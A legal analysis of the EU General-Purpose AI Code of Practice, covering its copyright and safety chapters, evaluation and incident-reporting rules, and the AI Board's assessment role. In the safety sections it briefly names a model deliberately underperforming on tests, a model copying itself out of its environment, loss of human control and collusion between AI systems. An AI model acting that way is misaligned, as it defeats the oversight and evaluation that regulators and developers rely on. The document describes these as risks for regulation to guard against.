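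The Commission in effect answered with its Opinion, which followed within days and found the Copyright chapter adequate unchanged. The drafters hold that the chapter only helps providers show that they have a copyright policy, and takes away none of creators' existing rights. The drafters also did not need the coalition's consent. European standards bodies work by consensus, but the experts who chaired the Code's working groups could adopt rules that many participants opposed, and they did.

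That is a good reply to the charge that the Code weakens copyright, but a poorer one to the charge that the Code does little to enforce it. A creator who wants to sue must first find out that a company used their work, and the chapter does not require signatories to disclose which works they used. The complaints procedure helps only a little, because complaints must be precise and substantiated, and the provider holds much of the evidence.

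Still, the coalition was asking for more than Article 53(1)(c) contains. The provision requires a copyright policy, and a code can cover that duty adequately without giving creators a way to trace their works. Creators have to rely mainly on Article 53(1)(d) for tracing. The stronger legal objection is that the Code does not address part of the copyright policy duty for third-party datasets.

### The missing summary of training content

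The AI Office published its template for the public summary on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the final Code and eight days before the Opinion. Every provider of a general-purpose model must use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code.

Providers use the template to describe their main sources of data, such as public datasets, licensed material, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data (material generated by other models). For crawled content, they list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of material taken, with a lower requirement for smaller companies. The list will probably include large news sites but not small poetry sites, and no creator can use it to establish that a provider copied a particular work.

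The digital-policy organisation Open Future regards the template as a possible first step but "a compromised one", weakened under pressure from major developers (*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*). It also criticises the timetable, under which models released from August 2025 need a summary immediately, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. By then, some models that rights holders complained about in 2025 may be obsolete.

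The Act's preamble partly supports the Commission on the level of detail. It describes a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. A complete list of works would go further than that, but it is not clear that a fuller list of domains would.

Even a good template would not mean that the Code covers the duty. Article 56(2)(b) lists the summary's level of detail as a subject for codes, and Article 56(6) made no exception for this duty. On a literal reading, the Code should cover all eight duties but omits this one.

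A code can sometimes cover a duty by referring to another document. If the Code had said "Signatories will publish the summary using the AI Office's template", few people would have objected, because the template existed by the time of the Opinion, its instructions were definite, and signatories would have promised to follow them. A reference to an unwritten document would have been much weaker, because an assessor could not have known what signatories were promising.

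None of the Code's measures commits providers to using the template. The best defence of this omission is that such a commitment would add nothing, because Article 53(1)(d) already requires them to use it. Codes exist to supply detail where the Act is vague, and here the Act leaves the detail to the template. There was probably no gap for the Code to fill, so the Commission's overall conclusion is defensible in substance, though the statement that the Code "covers" Article 53 is less so.

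The choice affected who had a say. The Code went through four rounds of written and oral feedback, while the AI Office wrote the template in-house, presented its preliminary ideas to the participants once and accepted written comments. Article 56(2)(b) suggests that the legislators expected the level of detail to be settled during the drafting of a code, which would have given rights holders more chances to argue for a longer list of domains.

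A signatory can point to the Code as evidence of its documentation and its copyright policy, but not of its summary. The AI Office will compare each signatory's published summary with the template, as it will for Meta, which did not sign the Code.

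## Does the Code cover the duties for models with systemic risk under Article 55?

The Safety and Security chapter has at least one commitment for each of the four duties in Article 55(1), so the Commission's finding is right in the limited sense that the chapter addresses every duty. But the chapter mostly governs how a provider makes decisions about risk, and leaves many of those decisions to the provider.

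The table compares the duties in *Article 55* with the text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, both as published by the Future of Life Institute.

| Duty | Commitments | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model | 3, with Appendix 3 | "At least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including adversarial testing |
| Article 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks | 1 to 5, 7, 8 and 10 | A written framework, a risk procedure, safeguards, reports and named responsibilities |
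| Article 55(1)(c): track, document and report serious incidents | 9 | Deadlines and a list of what each report must contain |
| Article 55(1)(d): adequate cybersecurity | 6, with Appendix 4 | A defined set of attackers and a list of protective measures |

Commitments 6 and 9 repeat the Act's phrases "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and "without undue delay", and their measures add detail. Commitment 8, on who in the company is responsible for risk, has no counterpart in Article 55, but the Act's preamble supports it. *Recital 114* gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of the policies that providers should have. Signatories have apparently found Commitment 8 hard to apply. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment, with a checklist for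 the measure where "the need for clarification is greatest".

The Commission's reported reasoning on this chapter is general. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited the range of evaluations, such as simulations and red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker), and the rules that evaluations be reproducible and inform decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. Neither Digital Policy Alert nor CADE reports separate reasoning on the Code's lighter treatment of some models or on its exceptions to external evaluation, so the defence of those provisions has to come from the Act and the Code.

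### Evaluation and cybersecurity

Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", but the Code prescribes no protocol. Signatories choose their own methods, but the results must be accurate within the test, be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. Evaluators must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

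This is a demanding standard, though not quite the one in the Act, which calls for standardised protocols. Under the Code, two signatories could test for the same danger in such different ways that nobody could compare the results, which standardised protocols would presumably prevent. The drafters justify this by saying that the science is young. The chapter's recitals describe finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge", and a protocol fixed in July 2025 would have become outdated.

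The cybersecurity commitment is more concrete. Each signatory defines a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and non-state groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure of their own. Appendix 4 lists protections, including encryption of the model's parameters, a register of every device that stores them, and isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out. A signatory can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective. Foreign intelligence services are not on the minimum list of attackers, so a signatory plans for them only if it counts them among "other expected threat actors".

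The Code's exemption for models less capable than one that anyone can download makes less sense for tampering than for theft. An intruder who secretly alters a mediocre model with 50 million users could do a lot of harm, even if the model is hardly worth stealing. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, so providers of these models still need adequate security, but the Code contains no guidance on what would be adequate for them.

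### The risk procedure

Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce the systemic risks of its models. Before it releases a model, it goes through a procedure of four steps. Take a company with a new model that is very good at writing software:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists the systemic risks of the model and writes scenarios for each. One risk is cyber offence, and one scenario is a criminal gang with little expertise using the model to break into a water company.
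2. **Analyse them.** It gathers background information, such as the record of past attacks, and tests the model. It then works out the path from the model to the harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria that it has already set in its Framework, usually as tiers of capability. One tier might be "can exploit known weaknesses in badly protected systems", and the next "can find and exploit unknown weaknesses without expert help".
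4. **Mitigate and repeat.** If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards, such as a filter on the model's outputs or access for vetted users only, and goes back to the first step. It can proceed only once it has judged the risks acceptable.

After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as when it gives the model access to new tools. It repeats the full procedure whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for the release no longer holds. It also repeats the procedure at least every six months for its most capable models, but can skip this if the model has not changed or if it will release a better one within a month.

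The AI Office does not approve models at any stage. It receives the Framework within five business days of the company's internal sign-off, and the Model Report by the time of release. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the company's reasons for going ahead with the release but need not include the evaluation results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the Office sees them.

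| Decision | What the Code fixes | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to assess | Four named risks | Which other risks count as systemic |
| How to test | Rigorous, state-of-the-art methods | The tests |
| How much risk is acceptable | Measurable tiers for the four named risks, and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
| How to reduce risk | Safeguards that hold up against attempts to defeat them | The safeguards |
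| Whether to release | Only if the risk is acceptable | The judgement that it is |

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface, finds the Code more prescriptive than the voluntary frameworks that companies had signed before, because it specifies what to test for, when to test and how to document the results. The brief also notes that the Code doesn't require any particular safety measure. The Code gives examples, from cleaning the training data to teaching the model to refuse some requests.

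### The four named risks and all the others

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The signatory looks for any other risks itself, starting from five types that match the interests in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The Code also lists model features that can give rise to risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of how the chapter applies to AI that acts on its own, notes that these include adaptive learning and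 collusion with other AI systems. The signatory then decides which of the risks it has considered are systemic.

If the signatory rejects a risk at this stage, the procedure requires no scenarios, tiers or external testing for it. The signatory treats a risk it keeps like the four named risks, except that it may use another criterion where measurable tiers would not suit the risk.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), which compares the AI Act with the EU's rules for online platforms, describes the outcome as a compromise. There was considerable tension during the drafting between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. The paper finds that the four named risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns and refer to fundamental rights only in a limited way, under manipulation.

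The Act's definition lists fundamental rights alongside public safety and does not rank the interests it protects. The Code cites "international approaches" and Recital 110 of the Act to justify its choice of four risks. The recital supports including those four but does not justify leaving out others. Among the dangers that international approaches had identified, it lists weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, but also "harmful bias and discrimination", disinformation and harm to privacy.

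A better argument rests on the definition itself, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Suppose a model ranks job applicants lower if they have women's names. If much weaker models have the same bias, a provider can say that the problem, however serious, is not specific to advanced capabilities. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter took this view of the Act's scope. In a statement published with the Code, they urged the Commission to make clear that it would apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems would still apply to a recruitment tool that used the model.

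That rules out some fundamental-rights risks but not all. A new model might be far better than its predecessors at working out a stranger's illnesses or sexuality from scattered posts. This risk grows with capability, and it could spread through hundreds of products without any of the companies that build them seeing its full extent. A signatory that applied the procedure honestly would identify the risk, but one that did not would be hard to catch. The Model Report has to describe the search and the risks found, but the Code does not expressly require a reason for each risk rejected, so the AI Office would have to ask for the company's records of its "key decisions".

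The Code therefore covers these risks in the sense of Article 56(6). The search for risks includes every interest in the definition of systemic risk, and Article 55 does not require a list of named risks. But the criticism is right that the Code treats risks differently. A signatory can decide that privacy is not a systemic risk of its model, but it cannot decide this about biological weapons. Nothing in the definition explains why privacy should depend on the provider's judgement.

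### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

According to Gil Gasiola, signatories judge risks by "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria". Suppose two companies test nearly identical models on the same 100 biology tasks, on which human experts average 60. Company A sets its limit at 60 and company B at 80, and each subtracts a safety margin of five points. If both models score 70, company A has to add safeguards before release because its working limit is 55, while company B can release its model unchanged because its working limit is 75. Both companies have applied their own criteria, as Measure 4.1 directs.

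Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, traces the problem to the Act, which in his view leaves systemic risk uncertain as a legal category and delegates key decisions about its content to private actors. The Code continues that delegation. Another objection is that Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, without an exception for risks they consider acceptable, whereas the fourth step of the Code's procedure starts only if the provider finds a risk unacceptable. A provider with lenient criteria might therefore never reach that step.

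The Code partly addresses this. Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout the model's life, whatever the result of the third step, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Company B also cannot pick its number freely. For each of the four named risks, it must define at least one tier that the model has not reached and justify how its criteria keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives a detailed version of that justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it would fail. Company B would have to explain in writing why a model that outperforms experts in biology is safe to release without further safeguards.

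The Act sets no level of acceptable risk, so if the Commission had found the Code inadequate for lacking one, it would have been enforcing a requirement that Article 55 does not contain. Still, the Commission's reported point that evaluations inform decisions on acceptability does not answer the objection, because Company B's evaluation informed its decision too.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a comparison of AI rules across jurisdictions, makes the more practical complaint that the Code gives too little guidance on how to turn tiers and thresholds into a working system of risk management. It also overstates the Code's strictness by saying that it requires "quantitative risk indicators". The tiers for the named risks must be measurable, but the estimates of probability and severity can be entirely qualitative. If anything, this strengthens the complaint about guidance, since an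 outsider can hardly check whether a risk is "moderate".

The Commission's position is legally sound, but the duty has practical effect only if someone at the AI Office can assess company B's justification and tell it that 80 is too high. The chairs evidently foresaw this need, as they called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for much higher pay to attract technical experts.

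### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory can do less work on a new model if it is no more dangerous than an existing one, which the Code terms a "safe reference model". The comparison is made separately for each risk, and the new model must pass three tests:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
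- There is no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, that suggests a materially greater risk.

If the model passes, the signatory does not have to bring in external evaluators for that risk before release, or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model passes for every risk, the signatory is also exempt from the six-monthly reports. It must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

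The weak point is that a model can qualify as a reference model without having gone through the Code's procedure. This is possible if the model was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, its characteristics are sufficiently visible to the signatory, and there are no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time. All three were already on the market, so each could in principle serve as its developer's reference model. Having no reason to think a model is unsafe is much weaker evidence of safety than an assessment, and Article 55 makes no exception for models that resemble older ones.

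The standard can also drift, because a model that completes the procedure as "similarly safe" can become the reference for the next one. If each of ten successive models scores one point higher than the last, and the company treats every increase as minor, the tenth is ten points above the original. The company's own tiers still apply at every step, so a model would not pass them unnoticed, but drift could leave the whole series without external evaluation.

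The defence of this concession is proportionality, which Article 56(2)(d) expressly requires. A model that can do nothing new adds little risk, and there is little point in paying outsiders to confirm that. Older models also matter less over time for the leading developers, whose new models score far above anything from mid-2025. The concession will mainly help companies behind the frontier, and there may be quite a few of them. The chairs wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, but the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and Soder and Prović estimated that about 33 models were above that threshold in July 2025. Such a company can use another firm's model as its reference only if it has enough information about that model. The Code assumes it does if it had enough access, including to the parameters, to carry out the full assessment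 itself. In practice, the reference is likely to be a model whose parameters anyone can download.

The grace period is harder to justify as proportionate. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover that it can help to make a pathogen, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The ban on proceeding with unacceptable risks still applies during that time. But until the signatory concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it can keep selling a model whose main evidence of safety no longer holds, without any external testing.

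### When a signatory can leave out external evaluators

The final text requires external evaluation alongside the company's own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for similarly safe or safer models. The second is for a signatory that has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. That signatory must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself in the Model Report. These terms are stricter than Soder and Prović's description of external evaluation as something that signatories do "under specific circumstances".

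The problem is that the company assesses both the candidates and its own search. Suppose two groups answer a four-week call. The company rejects one for inexperience in biology and the other for poor information security, widens its safety margin by an amount it chooses, and releases the model. It may have good reasons, but the AI Office finds out from a report that arrives with the release or up to three weeks later, when it is too late to arrange external tests before the release.

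Clear criteria for evaluators would help, and the AI Office has begun to develop them. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposal for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial independence. This is difficult because the Code excludes evaluators with any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, and an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer might well be excluded. The Office published its replies in October 2026 as its current views, which may change. So for more than a year after the Commission found the Code adequate, signatories had to apply this exception without settled criteria for who counts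 as qualified.

The exception does not make the Code legally inadequate, though, because the Act does not require external evaluation in every case. Recital 114 refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", and the "or" suggests that internal testing will sometimes be enough. The Code's general rule goes further than this, so its exceptions only bring it closer to what the Act requires.

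In a recent statement on its page about the workshop, the European Commission describes external evaluators as "a key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b), but that provision does not mention them. If the Commission came to treat them as part of the duty, a signatory that relied on a failed search for evaluators could follow the Code and still breach the Act. The recital would be the signatory's best defence, but recitals help to interpret the Act and are not binding on their own.

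After a model's release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The exception for signatories that look for evaluators and fail to find them does not apply here. These evaluators may well find what the company missed, but only after the public has started using the model.

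### One incident under Article 55(1)(c)

Suppose attackers use an AI model on 2 March to write software that permanently destroys a water company's control equipment. The model's provider finds the conversations in its logs on 9 March. Under the Act alone, the provider might finish investigating before reporting on 20 April, and argue that six weeks was not an "undue" delay.

If the provider has signed the Code, it has a timetable:

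| Date | Event or deadline | Rule in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | The provider learns of its model's involvement | The clock starts |
| 11 March | Initial report | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 8 April | Intermediate report | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| 20 April | The provider completes its corrective measures | The incident is resolved |
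| 19 June | Final report | Within 60 days of resolution |

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The analysis of root causes can come later, and the provider records anything it does not yet know. Since the first report does not have to be complete, the provider has no excuse for waiting until 20 April.

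The Code covers incidents to which a model led "directly or indirectly", so an incident may count even if attackers caused the damage. The same words appear in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and the European Commission (2025) interpreted them in draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Under those guidelines, an incident or malfunction causes harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The guidelines do not govern general-purpose models, but the same approach would probably cover a model that wrote the destructive software. In any case, the Code requires only a reasonable suspicion, so the provider cannot wait for proof.

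The word "irreversible" is more open to dispute. If engineers had restored the water supply within three days, the provider could argue that the two-day deadline did not apply. It would probably still have had to report by 14 March, because the Code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list such breaches separately, so the Code adds a category of incident as well as a deadline. The deadline for reporting a death is ten days.

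The deadline for reporting an incident starts only when a provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider that never looked would never face a deadline. The Code therefore also requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents.

The deadlines are also outer limits. Suppose a provider knows on the first day that its model is causing serious and continuing harm to people's health. The timetable allows 15 days, but Commitment 9 repeats the Act's words "without undue delay", so a provider that waited until day 15 to report without good reason would probably break both the Act and the Code.

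## What did the AI Board decide, and what is its endorsement worth?

The Board found the Code adequate, but little is public about why. The European Commission's page on the Board lists the Board's assessment and the Commission's Opinion as separate documents but summarises both in one sentence, which describes the Code as "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance with the Act. The summary includes no reservations or vote count. CADE and Digital Policy Alert report the Commission's reasoning but none from the Board, and there seems to be no public record of how the Member States voted or whether any objected.

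The Commission reached its conclusion without relying on the Board's. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission noted in its Opinion that the Board would issue a separate assessment, which suggests that the Commission finished its own comparison first.

### How the Board votes

Each Member State's representative serves on the Board for three years, renewable once, according to the European Commission's *Article 65* page. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, also attends without a vote, but it acts as the Board's secretariat, convenes its meetings and prepares its agendas. Commission staff therefore did the administrative work for both assessors, the Commission and the Board.

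The Board probably did not meet to assess the Code. It held its fourth meeting on 30 June 2025, ten days before the final Code came out, and its fifth on 24 October. It probably used the written procedure in the rules that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted at its first meeting. Under this procedure, the AI Office sends members a document and gives them at least five working days to vote. The Chair (Denmark at the time) and the Office may choose to invite comments first, for at least 14 days. Both stages would just have fitted into the 22 days between the final Code and the assessment if members had received a draft assessment on the first day.

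The Board tries to reach consensus in meetings, but it cannot use consensus in a written procedure, which requires a simple majority of all members, or 14 of the 27. A member that does not reply in time counts as agreeing. If five states voted for the assessment, 13 voted against and nine did not reply, the assessment would pass by 14 to 13.

If the Board used this procedure, its endorsement shows that no more than 13 states withheld their agreement. It does not show that 27 governments studied the Code and approved of it. Nor could a few worried states have forced a discussion, because only a majority of members can stop a written procedure and move the question to a meeting. (The Board had agreed in March 2025 to review its rules, so some details may have changed by the summer.)

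The members knew something about the text. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) record that in March they welcomed recent changes in the third draft, and that the AI Office planned a technical briefing on it for 3 April. Several members, whom the minutes do not name, also asked for more consultation of Member States and longer consultation periods. At the same meeting, the Board agreed that a member who wants its position recorded must say so explicitly.

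Outsiders can learn little about the August 2025 vote, partly because the AI Office must publish the minutes of meetings but only has to report the result of a written vote to the Board's members. Anyone can still apply for the Board's documents under the EU's general law on access to documents. A list of votes would show whether the Board was nearly unanimous or narrowly divided. A narrow vote would make its endorsement much weaker support for the Code.

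### Adviser or joint assessor?

Under Article 66 of the Act, the Board's general task is to advise and assist the Commission and the Member States. Under its own rules, it is "an independent advisory group", and Latham & Watkins also describes it as an advisory body.

For codes of practice, though, the original Article 56(6) made the Board an assessor alongside the AI Office, and Taylor Wessing (2025) lists assessing the codes as a task for both. The Board's general advisory status did not reduce that role, because a specific provision normally prevails over a general one.

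But the original paragraph contained no rule for a disagreement between the two bodies. The better reading is that each made its own assessment. Article 56(9) covers the case in which the AI Office finds a code inadequate after "its assessment" under paragraph 6, which implies that the Office's assessment was separate from the Board's. The two bodies evidently read the paragraph this way too, as they issued two documents. However, it required them to publish "their assessment", in the singular, so one could argue that they had to agree on one verdict and that without agreement there was no valid finding.

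If 15 states had objected to the Code's exemption for missing energy data, and the Board had found the Code inadequate while the Commission found it adequate, the Board's finding would not have triggered anything. The Commission's power to write common rules in place of a failed code depends on its own verdict, given as the AI Office, not the Board's. The Board also could not have made the drafters revise the text. The Commission, which enforces Chapter V, could have continued to accept the Code as evidence of compliance.

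The disagreement would still have had consequences. A company deciding whether to sign would have known that most Member States thought the Code fell short of the Act, and anyone challenging a signatory in court would have quoted the Board. The Commission would also have found it very hard to give the Code general validity. That required an implementing act, and the same 15 governments sat on the committee that would have voted on the draft. Under the examination procedure in Regulation 182/2011, the EU's general law on such committees, the Commission cannot adopt a draft that a simple majority of the committee's members oppose, unless it wins on appeal.

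Conversely, if the Commission had opposed the Code and the Board had favoured it, the Commission could have proposed common rules anyway. But it would have needed the committee's support, and governments that liked the Code could have resisted there. In both cases, the Member States could have stopped the Commission through the committee but not through the Board. The Board let them state their views publicly, which matters only if people can find out what the Board said and why.

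### What the endorsement does not do

#### It does not bind national courts

The Act lets the Board assess codes, but not issue binding interpretations of Articles 53 and 55. The Court of Justice has the final word on what EU law means, and national courts can refer questions to it when they are unsure.

Suppose a Dutch company builds a product on a signatory's model, then sues the signatory in the Netherlands for giving it too little information to build the product safely. If Dutch law allows the claim, the judge has to decide what Article 53(1)(b) requires. The Board's view that the Code covers that provision is not a defence, because the judge could find that the Code requires too little or that the signatory did not follow it.

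The judge might still give the assessment some weight. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a case about a Commission recommendation on occupational diseases, the Court of Justice held that recommendations are not binding but that national courts must consider them where they help to interpret other law. Whether this duty covers the Board's assessments is uncertain. Even if it does, a judge can learn much more from an explanation of why 14 days is long enough to answer a request for information than from the conclusion alone.

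#### It does not replace a committee vote

In July 2025, many lawyers expected the two assessments to be a first step. Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) said that the AI Office and the Board might approve the Code through an adequacy decision and that the Commission would then formally adopt it by implementing act. When the two findings came out, Partnership on AI, which had taken part in the drafting, reported in its blog post *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the Board and the Commission had "approved" the Code.

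The Board's vote could not have served as the committee's, even though the same governments take part in both. The two bodies answer different questions, since the Board assessed whether the Code covers the Act's duties, while the committee would have voted on a binding measure. They also count votes differently:

| | The Board | The committee for implementing acts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Board's rules of procedure | Regulation 182/2011 |
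| Votes needed for a positive result | 14 of 27 states | 15 of 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population |
| What the vote produces | A published assessment | An opinion that allows the Commission to adopt a binding act |

The 14 least populous Member States have well under a fifth of the EU's population. They could win a vote in the Board on their own, but would fall far short of the threshold for a positive opinion in the committee. Treating a Board endorsement as approval by the Member States would therefore deprive the larger states of a safeguard that the legislators gave them.

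#### It does not commit Member States on enforcement

The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so Member States have little to enforce under Chapter V. But Article 88 lets national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, ask the Commission to use its powers against a provider. A state that voted for the Code in 2025 can still make that request about a signatory in 2027. Its representative agreed that the Code covers certain duties, and made no promise about how any company would behave.

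National authorities also apply other laws to the same companies. A data protection authority can fine a signatory for unlawful use of personal data, and it must act independently of the government whose representative voted in the Board. Most national authorities with powers over AI have no role under Article 56(6), which does not limit what they can do.

### The 2026 amendment

The Board no longer assesses codes jointly with the Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 56(6), and the Commission now assesses codes on its own, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The final act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

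| Task | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |
| Publish the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
| Monitor whether participants achieve a code's objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Make the finding of inadequacy that opens the way to common rules | AI Office | AI Office |

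The new paragraph covered by the third row is untidily drafted. Its first sentence makes the Commission and the Board jointly responsible for monitoring whether a code's objectives are achieved. The second gives the Commission much the same task, with the Board only as an adviser. The sensible reading is that the Board still takes part in monitoring, but the Commission draws the conclusions.

#### What "utmost account" requires

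The Act does not define "utmost account", but the phrase is common in EU law. The closest parallel is the advisory procedure in Regulation 182/2011, a second, lighter procedure for implementing acts. The committee gives an opinion, and the Commission decides "taking the utmost account" of it, but can adopt the act even if the committee is against it.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also uses the phrase "utmost account". A national authority must take utmost account of certain opinions of the European Data Protection Board and report within two weeks whether it will keep or change its draft decision. If the authority does not intend to follow the opinion, the Data Protection Board can settle the matter with a binding decision, a step that has no equivalent in the AI Act. The legislators would not have needed that step if "utmost account" already meant "obey".

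The Court of Justice gave "utmost account" more force in *KPN* (2016), a case on telecoms prices. It held that national regulators, who had to take utmost account of a Commission recommendation, must in principle follow it and could depart from it only if they gave reasons. The situation was different, though, because the telecoms directive expressly required regulators to explain a departure, and the recommendation was meant to make 28 national regulators act alike. That need for consistency doesn't arise when the Commission alone assesses a single code.

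The Commission therefore probably has to obtain the Board's opinion before it decides, consider the Board's points seriously, and be able to explain why it rejects any important one. If 20 states told it that the energy exemption contradicts Annex XI, the Commission could still find a revised Code adequate, but its assessment would have to address the objection. If the Board sent only one sentence of agreement, taking "utmost account" of it would require almost nothing, because there would be no argument to answer.

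#### Did the change demote the Board?

In law, the amendment ended the Board's separate verdict on adequacy and its duty to publish one. It also changes how the Commission and the Board work in practice. In 2025 the Commission wrote its Opinion before the Board made its assessment. The new wording rules out that order, since the Commission can only take account of an opinion it has received. The Board also kept issuing separate assessments until the old rules ended. On 9 July 2026, 18 days before the change took effect, it found a second code adequate, on the labelling of AI-generated content.

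The legislators gave no clear reason for the demotion. Recital 41 of the Omnibus justifies ending approval by implementing act on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect", but it does not mention the Board.

In practice the Board lost less than the new wording suggests, because its disagreement would have had no automatic consequences under the old rules either. Having to give its opinion first could even increase its influence, if members use the opinion to make specific objections while the Commission is still undecided. With the second code, the Board also had a chance to influence the text through comments, which a vote on the finished version cannot do. Member States sent in comments on the drafts through the Board, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting*, and Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports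 that the Board reviewed the final version at its meeting in June 2026, about four weeks before the assessment.

The greater loss may be to the public. Article 56(6) now requires only the Commission to publish its assessment. The Board can still issue opinions on its own initiative, but if it criticised a future version of the Code in writing, Article 56(6) would not require anyone to publish the criticism. If it stayed unpublished, readers would have to rely on the Commission's account of an opinion the Commission had rejected.

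## What legal effect does a finding of adequacy have?

The Commission and the Board found the Code "adequate", but the articles of the Act that give a code its legal effect, 53(4) and 55(2), refer to an "approved" code. Under these articles, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". If the findings of 1 August 2025 counted as approval, signatories did not have to show this when the duties began to apply the next day. If they did not, signatories such as OpenAI and Google were in much the same legal position as Meta, which had refused to sign.

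The Act does not define "approved". Under the original Article 56(6), the word could refer to either the adequacy assessment in the first subparagraph or the implementing act in the second. The Commission and the Board made the assessment, but there is no sign that the Commission adopted an implementing act for the Code.

### Two readings of "approved"

The case for the implementing act rests on the verb "approve". The second subparagraph let the Commission "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity", according to SpringLex (2024), an online edition of the Act, while the first used only "assess" and "adequacy". The original Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, also let the Commission adopt implementing acts "to approve" a code, and the Act's preamble uses the verb in the same way. Lawyers normally presume that a word keeps its meaning throughout a law.

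The argument that the assessment counts as approval starts with the rest of Article 53(4). Its first sentence lets providers rely on "codes of practice within the meaning of Article 56" and does not mention approval. Only the last sentence, which covers providers that do not adhere to a code, mentions it. If only an implementing act could approve a code, a signatory could have relied on the Code under the first sentence and still have had to prove alternative means of compliance under the last. Article 55(2) has the same structure and would have created the same problem.

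The implementing act was also optional. The preamble describes codes as a central tool for compliance, and it would be odd if the Commission could have made them useless by never submitting a draft act to the Member States' committee.

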